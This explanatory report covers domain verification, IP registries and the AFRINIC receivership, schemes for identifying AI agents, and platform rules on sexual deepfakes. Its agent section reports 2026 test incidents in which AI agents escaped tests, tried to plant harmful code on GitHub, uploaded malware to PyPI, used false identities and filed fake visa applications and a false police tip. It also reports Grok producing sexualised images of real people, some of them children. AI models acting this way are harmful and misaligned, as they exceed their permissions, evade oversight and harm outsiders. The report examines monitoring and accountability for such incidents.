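The 15-day period is the most obvious weakness in ICANN's version, because a two-day phishing campaign ends before the registrar has to confirm anything. The GAC therefore wants registrars to finish the check before a name starts working, and has proposed continuing talks until ICANN's March 2027 meeting in Lisbon.

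Registrars remain sceptical of earlier verification and have asked for more evidence from country-code domains. CENTR, whose members run many of those domains, recommends checks based on risk, so that registrars don't treat every customer as a possible criminal. It says that smaller registries often lack automated tools and access to official records. It also attributes the low level of abuse under European country-code domains to a combination of measures, including cooperation with the authorities. Earlier verification on its own may therefore achieve less than the governments hope.

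## IP address registries: neutrality, and what happens when one fails

The regional internet registries (RIRs) can change their records of who holds which IP addresses, but they can't switch off a network. They have tried to stay out of political conflicts, since networks in countries hostile to each other rely on the same records. They are more vulnerable to internal problems. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, has been in receivership since a legal fight with one of its members left it without a working board.

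### What a registry can and can't withdraw

Registries allocate blocks of IP addresses to internet providers, cloud companies, universities and other organisations. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older kind, IPv4, and the registries have few left, so holders now sell or lease theirs to each other. The newer kind, IPv6, is plentiful, but most networks still need some IPv4 addresses.

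| What the registry can withdraw | What it is for | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| The registration record | Showing who holds a block | The holder may struggle to convince a new internet provider that the block is its own |
| The routing certificate | Letting the holder sign statements about which network may use the block | The block loses some protection against hijacking |
| The reverse lookup | Translating an address back into a domain name | Many mail servers reject the holder's email |

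None of these stops traffic that is already flowing. Networks announce directly to one another which addresses they can reach, and each network's operator decides which announcements to accept. Many operators check announcements against the signed statements, of which AFRINIC's members maintain 11,071, and reject an announcement if the statement names a different network. If the registry revokes the certificate, the statement disappears, but most networks still accept an announcement that has no statement.

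A registry could do more damage by giving the block to someone else. The new holder could sign a statement naming its own network, and many large networks would then reject the old holder's announcements. But the registry would still rely on thousands of independent companies to act on its record.

The organisations that hold addresses are generally the registry's members, and they elect its board. At RIPE NCC, which covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, each member has one vote however many addresses it holds, while the Asia-Pacific registry gives larger holders more votes. Rules for allocating addresses come from open meetings and mailing lists, which non-members can join. Governments can take part but have no veto.

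### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which help computers look up domain names. He also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their IP addresses.

ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN's mission did not include punishing countries or restricting access to the internet, and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own. He argued that doing so would damage trust in the whole system and cut people off from reliable information.

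RIPE NCC's board held that wars and political disputes should not affect the means of communication, including the correct registration of addresses. It also had a practical reason to stay neutral, because RIPE NCC serves both Russia and Ukraine. If it had deleted Russian records, its list of who was using which addresses would have become inaccurate, and the Russian networks could still have announced those addresses. Other governments might also have made their own requests or set up rival registries. Either outcome would have harmed most of RIPE NCC's members much more than Ukraine.

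### Sanctions and the limits of neutrality

RIPE NCC can turn down a minister's request, but it must comply with EU sanctions because it is a Dutch association. The Dutch foreign ministry treats registered IP addresses as economic resources, and EU law requires companies to freeze economic resources belonging to anyone on a sanctions list.

RIPE NCC therefore freezes the registration without deleting it. Suppose the EU sanctions a Russian bank that holds IP addresses. The bank can't get more addresses from RIPE NCC or transfer its existing ones, but they stay in the record and the bank can keep using them. RIPE NCC screens its members against the sanctions lists and investigates possible matches, sometimes by tracing a company's owners, because the sanctions also cover businesses that a listed person controls.

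Freezing registrations satisfies the law and does little to reduce the accuracy of the record. It works because the sanctions target particular people and companies. If a law required RIPE NCC to delete every Russian registration, this compromise would not be possible, and RIPE NCC's neutrality would depend on whether the Dutch government and the EU wanted to preserve it.

### AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation

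Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese address broker Lu Heng, obtained 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses from AFRINIC between 2013 and 2016. At $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million. The company mostly leases its addresses to others.

AFRINIC allocates addresses according to need, for use in its region. Kayihura (2022), its chief executive at the time, reports in *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* that AFRINIC wrote to Cloud Innovation on 10 March 2021 alleging breaches of their agreement. AFRINIC then moved to take back the company's addresses. Cloud Innovation denies any breach, and no court has made a final ruling on the question.

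The data company IPinfo has the best available figures on where the addresses are. On 24 October 2026 it detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside the region, 81% of them in Cloud Innovation's blocks. Emmanuel Vitus, a consultant who has written several articles critical of Cloud Innovation, reports these figures in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* and accepts that they don't prove a breach. The Cloud Innovation addresses detected outside the region are only about 6% of its holding, and the figures don't show where customers use the rest.

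Cloud Innovation responded to the 2021 letter with lawsuits. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings up to October 2023, and Cloud Innovation brought 32 of them. Many were short-lived applications within the same dispute, but some were serious:

| Date filed | What Cloud Innovation asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | An injunction | Granted, then lifted in July 2021 |
| May 2021 | A change to AFRINIC's register of members, and $1.8 billion | Still open in October 2023 |
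| July 2021 | A freeze on AFRINIC's accounts at two banks | Granted, then void from October 2021 |
| September 2021 | Seizure of AFRINIC's 6.9 million unused addresses | Rejected within days |
| December 2021 | A further injunction | Granted |

AFRINIC compiled the list itself, though it includes AFRINIC's defeats. Cloud Innovation says a 2021 order stopped AFRINIC from ending the company's membership or reclaiming its addresses.

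### The receivership

By 2023 AFRINIC had no chief executive and only four directors, one fewer than its bylaws required for a board meeting. In March Cloud Innovation asked a Mauritian court to appoint a receiver, an outside administrator who would preserve the registry's assets.

AFRINIC sent lawyers to oppose the request, but the judge excluded them because no working board had authorised them to appear, according to the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024). A senior employee asked to speak for the staff, and she turned him down for the same reason. AFRINIC had wanted to argue that Cloud Innovation had caused the crisis, but nobody could do so on its behalf. On 12 September 2023 the judge appointed Mauritius's Official Receiver and gave him six months to organise the election of a new board.

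A director, Benjamin Eshun, appealed in AFRINIC's name on 28 September. The appeal judges found that his term had expired ten days earlier, so he had no authority to appeal. AFRINIC therefore couldn't contest the receivership until the receiver held an election to give it a board. The court restored the receiver's appointment in October 2024 and gave him two more months, according to the Number Resource Organization (NRO), through which the five registries coordinate.

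### Two elections

A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025 and held the election that June. ICANN asked the court to replace the nominations committee. The judge ruled that ICANN had no standing and criticised it for obstructing the formation of a board. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) calls ICANN's intervention an overreach. The project is a group of academics who are also highly critical of Lu Heng.

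ICANN's worries about the election soon looked more reasonable. On the day of in-person voting, one party claimed to hold powers of attorney for nearly half of AFRINIC's members, according to *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) by ISPA, the association of South African internet providers. One member arrived to find somebody else already voting in its name. AFRINIC's rules let a member carry only five proxies, but the organisers had set no limit on powers of attorney. Dabee annulled the election two days later.

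Cloud Innovation then asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that depended on the registry. ICANN (2025) opposed this in an open letter, calling the petition one member's attempt to gain control for commercial reasons. It also insisted that IP addresses are not a registry's assets, which matters because a liquidator normally sells a company's assets to pay its creditors.

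Mauritius's prime minister ordered an investigation of AFRINIC in July 2025. ISPA said the investigation would also protect AFRINIC from being wound up. A court halted it, according to *Mauritius court blocks government overreach in AFRINIC dispute*, published by BTW Media, an outlet sympathetic to Cloud Innovation.

The second election, in September 2025, went better. The plan allowed only online voting, with no proxies or powers of attorney, and members chose eight directors. Dabee applied the next month to end the receivership.

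### The position in late 2026

AFRINIC has a board again but still has a receiver. Cloud Innovation opposed the receiver's release and asked for a second receiver, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026). The board has chosen Mike Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN board member, as chief executive from January 2027. The board needed the receiver's consent to appoint him.

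The latest dispute is about Mauritius's company register, which has listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC since 9 October 2026. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, explains that such an entry can carry rights under company law, including a say in choosing directors. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that directed AFRINIC to add it. AFRINIC points to an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as simply a "resource member", the ordinary status of an address holder. The receiver has demanded the entry's removal.

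The two sides are closer than their statements suggest. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, Lu Heng accepts that an earlier listing in the category for directors was a mistake and says his company did not gain a board seat, but he still claims a member's rights under company law. Cloud Innovation was still contesting the removal demand in early December, according to *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026).

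The petition to dissolve AFRINIC also remains open. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join that case (AFRINIC, 2026). In CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, Vitus cites an unnamed judge who expects the case back in court in February 2027, but reports finding no published order that sets the date.

### One country's court and a continent's registry

AFRINIC's governance collapsed, but its services largely continued. According to its accounts, it ended 2025 with $20.4 million in cash, about four years of operating costs. In November 2026 it held a public policy meeting in Cape Town. A registry without a board can evidently maintain its records for years, but it is much less able to change its rules, settle disputes or defend itself in court.

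Each registry has a monopoly in its region, so AFRINIC's members can't switch to another one the way a domain registrar's customers can. This supports Cloud Innovation's best argument, which is that it needed an independent court to review AFRINIC's decision because losing its addresses could destroy its business. The courts also protected AFRINIC at times, for example by refusing to let Cloud Innovation seize the unused addresses.

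But the court was applying Mauritian company law to a body whose decisions affect networks in dozens of countries. It asked who could lawfully speak for the company, and for long periods only the receiver could. Other African governments had no authority over AFRINIC, and Mauritius's own government struggled to intervene. Independence from governments had protected the registries from requests like Ukraine's, but it also meant that no public authority was responsible for getting AFRINIC working again. A well-funded member could keep returning to court, while the more than 2,000 other members had to organise across a continent.

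### Rules for replacing a registry

ICANN recognises each registry under criteria from 2001, known as ICP-2. These say how a region gets a registry but include no procedure for removing one. The registries' elected advisers on number policy have drafted a replacement, which NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* summarises. It has four main parts:

- **Audits.** Each registry would have a regular audit every five years, and a serious concern could lead to a separate review.
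- **Rehabilitation.** A registry in serious breach would first get a plan and a deadline for putting things right.
- **Withdrawal of recognition.** ICANN could withdraw recognition only with the support of two thirds of the other registries. With four others, that means three.
- **Emergency operator.** If a registry could no longer provide its services, ICANN and two thirds of the registries could bring in a temporary operator for up to 90 days. A registry could also request one for itself.

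Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* notes that an earlier draft required unanimity to start emergency operation. The lower threshold stops one registry from blocking emergency operation, and the two-thirds rule on recognition stops ICANN from acting alone. But the registries would still judge one another, and may hesitate to set a precedent that could later apply to them.

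The draft would have helped AFRINIC's members in some ways. An early review might have revealed that the board was shrinking before it lost its quorum. But 90 days is short compared with a receivership of more than three years, and a temporary operator would need an up-to-date copy of the records. In July 2025 ICANN was still asking AFRINIC's receiver whether adequate backups existed.

National courts would be the harder obstacle. The 2023 order that appointed the receiver also barred AFRINIC from submitting to any takeover or outside "management control". An emergency operator might have needed the Mauritian court's permission to begin, even if ICANN and the other registries had agreed.

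The advisers gave the draft to the NRO's executive council in July 2026 and published it on 1 September. The council planned to present updates at the registries' and ICANN's meetings in October and to begin approval before the end of the year. The council and ICANN had not yet decided how approval would work when the council last revised the NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* on 4 September.

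## Identifying and detecting AI agents on the internet

A website can see the IP address a request came from, but it often can't tell whether the sender is an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that takes actions online by itself, such as filling in forms or buying things. Many agents run in rented data centres, so the address may identify only the data centre's owner, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The site doesn't learn who runs the agent, what its user has allowed it to do, or whom to contact if it misbehaves.

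Older ways of recognising bots don't reliably identify AI agents. Programs usually send a short label naming themselves, but anyone can copy it. Some companies publish the IP addresses their bots use, which helps only if nobody else shares those addresses. Chan adds in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that agents' ability to process images could make CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, even less effective. Several companies that run parts of the domain name system or deliver websites now want to tie agents to domain names instead.

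### One signed request, from lookup to verification

Suppose a travel company owns the domain name travel.example and its booking agent visits a hotel's website. The hotel uses a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. Under Web Bot Auth, the signed-request method that Cloudflare uses, the visit would go as follows:

1. **Publication.** The travel company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a file on travel.example.
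2. **Signing.** The agent's request includes the name travel.example, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key. The signature covers the hotel site's name, so nobody can reuse it at another site.
3. **Lookup.** The delivery network looks up travel.example in the domain name system and downloads the public key.
4. **Verification.** It uses the key to check the signature, and confirms that the signature is meant for the hotel's site and hasn't expired.
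5. **Decision.** The hotel's settings determine whether the agent gets in, gets limited access or is turned away.

If the check succeeds, the hotel knows that someone with the travel company's private key signed the request. It can complain to the company, and the registrar holds contact details for the domain name. But the hotel doesn't know whether a customer approved the booking. The signature also doesn't have to cover the contents of the request, so it may be poor evidence of what the agent asked for.

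A valid signature does not show that the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can buy a domain for a few dollars, sign every request correctly and switch to a new domain when complaints arrive. Sites would therefore need to judge a domain by its record, which is difficult when the domain is new.

### What the competing schemes prove

Signed requests let a website identify the agent visiting it, whereas most competing schemes help a program find an agent and confirm that it has reached the right one.

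*ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a presentation to registries and registrars, describes the four steps of the Agent Name Service (ANS), which the registrar GoDaddy backs. First, an operator registers a name such as payments.example.agent, along with the agent's internet address and public key. Second, another program looks up the name and receives the address and a list of what the agent can do. Third, a certificate like those that websites use confirms the agent's identity. Fourth, the two programs communicate over a secure connection.

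Bladel's example of the danger is an agent that takes a family's money for a holiday and disappears. ANS could show the family which domain name the agent used, but it would not stop a fraudster who had registered that name properly.

DNSid, from the registry company Identity Digital (2026), mainly records who owns an AI agent. It links the agent to an owner through a domain name and tracks transfers and revocations. Other systems must check the agent itself and enforce rules on what it does. DNSid could therefore help an investigator find out who owned an agent, but a site would need something else to confirm that the program contacting it is that agent.

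DNS-AID puts an agent's address and pointers to further information directly into the domain name system. It requires DNSSEC, a set of signatures that show whether anyone has altered a domain's records. Four researchers at Verisign, the .com registry, point out in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar et al., 2026) that both DNS-AID and ANS need several lookups before two agents can connect. They asked whether one record could hold everything a program needs.

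They estimated the size of the reply in bytes:

| Part of the reply | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The agent's address | 108 |
| What it can do | 494 |
| The protocol it uses | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| Names and other overhead | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** |

The recommended limit for a reply in a single packet is 1,232 bytes, which leaves 206 bytes unused. An agent could therefore use up to 700 bytes to list its abilities. In the researchers' data, 95% of lists were 572 characters or shorter, but the longest 1% were at least 1,918 characters. Agents with lists that long would need to shorten them or use a slower type of connection.

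The study's data came from public lists of online services and software tools, because few data sets on working agents exist. Only 21.7% of the 62,739 tool servers in the study had a list of abilities that its method could detect. The study measured only size, so it doesn't show that one record would be faster or safer in practice.

| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What it leaves unproved | What its sponsor sells |
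|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | The agent holds the certificate for its registered name | Whether it is honest or has its user's permission | GoDaddy sells domain names and website certificates |
| DNSid | Who the recorded owner is, and whether the record is still valid | Whether the program making contact is that agent | Identity Digital runs registries and sells domain names |
| DNS-AID | The domain's holder published this address and information | Whether the agent behaves as described | Infoblox sells tools for managing and securing domain name systems |
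| Verisign's single record | Much the same as DNS-AID, with one lookup | The same, and whether it works with live agents | Verisign sells .com names through registrars |
| Signed requests | Someone with the domain's private key signed the request | Whether the request is harmless or authorised | Cloudflare sells website delivery and protection from bots |

All of these sponsors would gain if agents came to depend on their systems. Bladel told the domain industry that there could be more than a billion agents by 2030, compared with about 350 million registered domain names today. Sales might grow much less than this suggests, since a company can put thousands of agents under a single name at no extra cost. The commercial interest isn't a reason to reject the idea, though. Domain names already work across borders, and registrars have procedures for handling complaints about them.

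### Adoption and standards

Signed requests are the most developed method of identifying AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the underlying signature method in 2024 and set up a working group on its use by bots in 2025. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent that year, and Amazon and Akamai joined Cloudflare in supporting signature checks. But signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person, a harmless program or an agent whose operator wants to hide.

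The naming schemes are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, GoDaddy was still urging other registrars and registries to build support for ANS, and Identity Digital had just launched DNSid. *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Williams, 2026) lists ANS, DNS-AID and DNSid as IETF drafts. These were individual proposals, which anyone can submit and which have no official standing unless a working group adopts them.

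Other organisations have mostly chosen foundations other than the domain name system (DNS). Williams examined 18 proposals on agent identity at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and found that 16 relied on other systems. None cited the DNS proposals by name. At the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, the main programme for AI agents had three projects and seven candidates, none built around domain names. AGNTCY, another project there, deliberately chose a different method of finding agents.

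Williams works for Infoblox and helped write DNS-AID, so he has an interest in persuading these bodies to change course. His survey is more credible because it shows how little support his own approach had won. If the bodies don't converge, a site may have to support several kinds of identity, or accept only agents that use the kind its delivery network recognises.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

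Schemes for identifying AI agents depend on someone monitoring for agent activity. But in several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested acted on outside systems without permission, and the people affected usually learned of it from the organisation running the test.

| Incident | First known action | Who identified the agent's actions | Delay | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25 July | The institute's security team | Up to 3 days | The institute told GitHub and other affected parties |
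| Three cases in Anthropic's security tests | April | Anthropic, from its own records | About 3 months | Anthropic told its testing partner and contacted the three organisations |
| A fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic, in a wider search | At least 6 months | Anthropic told the affected party |
| US visa applications | May | Anthropic, from its own records | Up to 5 months until officials knew | Anthropic told US officials |
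| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 81 days until the police knew | Anthropic told the police |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could solve a security challenge with internet access and without the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including an attempt to add harmful code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

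On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A volunteer who maintained the project had separately refused the code but could hardly have known to contact a British government body, because the agent was using false identities. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with.

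Anthropic took much longer to find its first cases. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff examined 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the access.

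In one of these cases, an outside operator did act quickly. The agent had uploaded harmful software to PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. PyPI learned about the agent only when Anthropic told it, so an operator can limit the damage without knowing who or what is responsible.

The first search also missed a case, which suggests that keeping records doesn't help much until someone knows which ones to read. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the case dated from January and that its records were in a separate batch. Anthropic found it in a much larger search, which covered 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

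In October Anthropic reported a further set of less serious actions, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on access to data. Some involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world effects minimal and says the company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and says officials had not processed any of them by the time reviewers found them.

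An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

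Claude left the name and contact fields blank when it submitted a tip, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). If the tip had carried a signature from Anthropic's domain, the site could have rejected it as automated, or the police could have known which company to call in July. This would have worked only if the site checked signatures, which few small public websites are likely to do unless their content delivery network does it for them.

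Signatures would have helped less in the AISI case, because an agent that invents identities has no reason to sign its requests. An operator could add the signature at the edge of its own network, where the agent can't remove it, and block traffic that leaves by any other route. This protects outsiders only if the operator wants to be identified.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests. Anthropic has also introduced a monitor that can block an attempt to escape a test, end the task and alert a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI is adding live monitoring too. These changes should shorten the delays, but outsiders will still depend on the operator to tell them about incidents.

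### Network logs as evidence

Justin Philip Flores, who develops education technology, argues in CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* that ordinary network records can be used to hold AI companies to account. In his best example, a model that Alibaba was developing began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, and Alibaba's firewall, which monitors and filters network traffic, flagged the activity. Anthropic, by contrast, had its records for about three months before it looked at them.

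The AISI case supports Flores, since ordinary security monitoring also raised the alarm there. But conspicuous traffic triggered both alerts. A single false tip sent through a public form looks like any other visit, and nothing obvious would make a firewall block it. A company has to read transcripts of what the model wrote and did to find such cases. Flores accepts that today's network defences miss harms in the content of a conversation.

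Network logs are more useful for checking an operator's account of events afterwards. A website's log can show when a request arrived and from which address, and a cloud company's log can show which customer was using that address. An AI company can't alter either log. Investigators could compare both with the company's transcripts if all these records still existed. A site that kept its logs for 30 days would have had none left to compare when Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police after 81 days.

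Flores wants to go further and create a protocol for AI services modelled on email, where the receiving company checks who sent a message and tracks the sender's reputation. Governments could require it of any AI service that they buy or that children can use. Flores has written such a specification and submitted it to the IETF, so he has an interest in its success. The specification covers what AI services deliver to people, and someone would have to adapt it for agents that visit websites.

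### Privacy, anonymity and small developers

Keeping logs is easiest to justify for a company's own tests, which seldom involve customers' private lives. Once people use agents for everyday tasks, the logs may show which doctor someone visited, what they bought and whom they wrote to. An agent's operator could see all of this in one place, whereas each website receives only its own part. Chan warns that systems for monitoring agents could enable surveillance or leak information to attackers.

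The privacy risk of logging AI agents' activity depends largely on what the logs contain and who can read them. Encryption hides the contents of most web traffic from outsiders, but they can still see its destination, timing and volume. A rule could require operators to keep a record of an agent's actions for a fixed period and release it only on a legal request. This would intrude much less than letting a government or network company read the traffic as it passes, but it would also detect less.

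Anonymity is harder to protect when people run their own agents. When ChatGPT's agent signs a request, the site learns that OpenAI runs the agent, but not which customer is using it. A person who runs an agent under a personal domain name would reveal the same identity to every site. Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards from 2024, offers a partial alternative by having a trusted company vouch for a visitor without letting the site identify that person. This weakens accountability because a site that receives a harmful request can't trace it to anyone without help.

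Sites that turn away unsigned bots must decide which unsigned visitors are bots. They will sometimes mistake people for bots, and people who use Tor or other privacy tools are likely to suffer most. Tor traffic was a good warning sign on AISI's testing system, where nobody was supposed to be using Tor, but it would be a poor one on a public website because journalists and dissidents use Tor too. A police tip line has particular reason to be careful, because some witnesses will come forward only if they can stay anonymous.

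The keys and domain name cost a small developer very little, but getting sites to trust them may be much harder. If a few content delivery networks decide which agents count as legitimate, a new agent could fail to reach much of the web even though its signature is valid. Similarly, people who run small mail servers have long complained that the big email providers reject their messages even when they follow the rules.

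Chan raises a related concern that a company that blocks bots might favor certain agents by secretly exempting them or letting them make more requests, especially if it also develops agents or has a deal with a company that does. He had seen no clear evidence of this and recommended monitoring rather than new rules. A delivery network could address part of the concern by publishing its criteria and letting rejected developers appeal.

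### What firms and governments should each build

Chan would leave most agent infrastructure to private firms. Companies want customers to trust their agents, so they have good reason to build spending limits, undo functions and ways for agents to identify themselves. Websites also have reason to sort useful agents from harmful ones. Governments might lack the skills to build these systems, and people might avoid government-run ones for fear of surveillance or censorship.

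Chan sees one task that clearly needs a government. If a business's agent shows an official ID to a supplier, the supplier needs a way to confirm that the ID is genuine, such as a public key that the government provides. This would cost little in countries that already have digital IDs. Otherwise, he wants governments to monitor whether private systems are secure, treat agents fairly and work with one another. If the systems fall short, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies or set up institutions to provide what is missing.

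Chan expects firms to do less about risks to people other than their customers, since few people choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. He suggests that companies combine anonymised data to spot large failures. He also suggests circuit breakers that could briefly restrict agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges already do with trading.

The 2026 incidents fit this part of his argument well. The Philadelphia police and the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered were not its customers, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Governments have started to respond. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. A more specific rule could set a deadline for notifying outsiders when an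 agent has acted on their systems, which would help even those who don't check signatures or logs.

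## Platforms, app stores and model hubs: policing what AI produces

Several companies can limit the spread of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake intimate images of real people. A social network can delete posts containing them, and an app store can remove the app that produced them, but only the company running the AI model can refuse to make the images.

### Six places to stop one image

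A teenager might pay for a "nudify" app, give it a classmate's photo and post the result on a social network. The app's developer may have built it on a free model from a model hub, a site that hosts AI models for others to download or run. A search engine may later lead strangers to the post.

| Operator | What it can do | When it can act | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse the request | Before the image exists | Images people have already made |
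| Model hub | Delete the model | Once it learns what the model is for | Downloaded copies of the model |
| App store | Withdraw the app | At review, or after a complaint | Installed copies, and websites that do the same thing |
| Platform | Delete the post and block copies | At upload, or after a report | Copies people have saved or posted elsewhere |
| Search engine | Remove the link | After a request | The page itself |
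| Payment company | Stop card payments | After its own review or a court order | Free tools, and payments by other means |

An operator can delete a file or a link in seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding the image, reporting it and persuading the operator to act. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan tested how X responds to reports by posting 50 AI-generated nude images, then reporting half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. US copyright law gave X a strong reason to respond to a notice, and no comparable federal law then covered intimate images.

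### Duties in the EU, the United States and China

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act | AI labelling rules of 2025 |
| What starts the process | A notice, or the company's own risk assessment | A request from the person shown | An upload, or a new app |
| Deadline | No fixed number of hours | 48 hours | Before an app goes on sale; no fixed hours for posts |
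| App stores | Covered | Mostly outside the law | Must check how AI apps label their output |
| Enforcer | European Commission and national regulators | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that host other people's content, including model hubs, to accept notices of illegal material and decide on them in a timely way. A host that knows about an illegal image and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Platforms must prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations approved by national regulators, but the platforms still make the decision. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm, and reduce those risks.

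The Commission can fine these largest companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in late 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches, not intimate images. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked an EU court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X.

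The Take It Down Act is much narrower. It covers sites and apps whose main purpose is to let users share content. That includes social networks but probably not app stores, search engines or nudify apps that only make images. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that they didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

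This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and within a day the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform that misses the deadline. The FTC depends on these reports because outsiders can't see when a victim sent a request.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, centre on labels. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for realistic output, a visible one on the content. Platforms then check what users upload:

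1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice telling viewers so.
2. If the metadata has no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice describes it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected.

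In China, app stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labelling before listing it. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China said that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 items. The labelling rules had not yet taken effect, and the totals don't show how many items were sexual deepfakes. A label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, since a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake. China relies on its separate ban on pornography to remove such images.

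On 2 December 2026 the EU went further and banned the tools. The AI Act now prohibits selling or using a system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

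### Grok and the images on X

In late December 2025, many people on X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. X and xAI belonged to the same group, so it could have stopped the images either when Grok made them or when they appeared on X.

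The most widely quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* explains that CCDH examined a sample of 20,000 posts out of 4.6 million. It judged 65% of the sampled images to be sexualised and 0.5% to show children:

4.6 million × 65% ≈ 3 million sexualised images

4.6 million × 0.5% = 23,000 images of children

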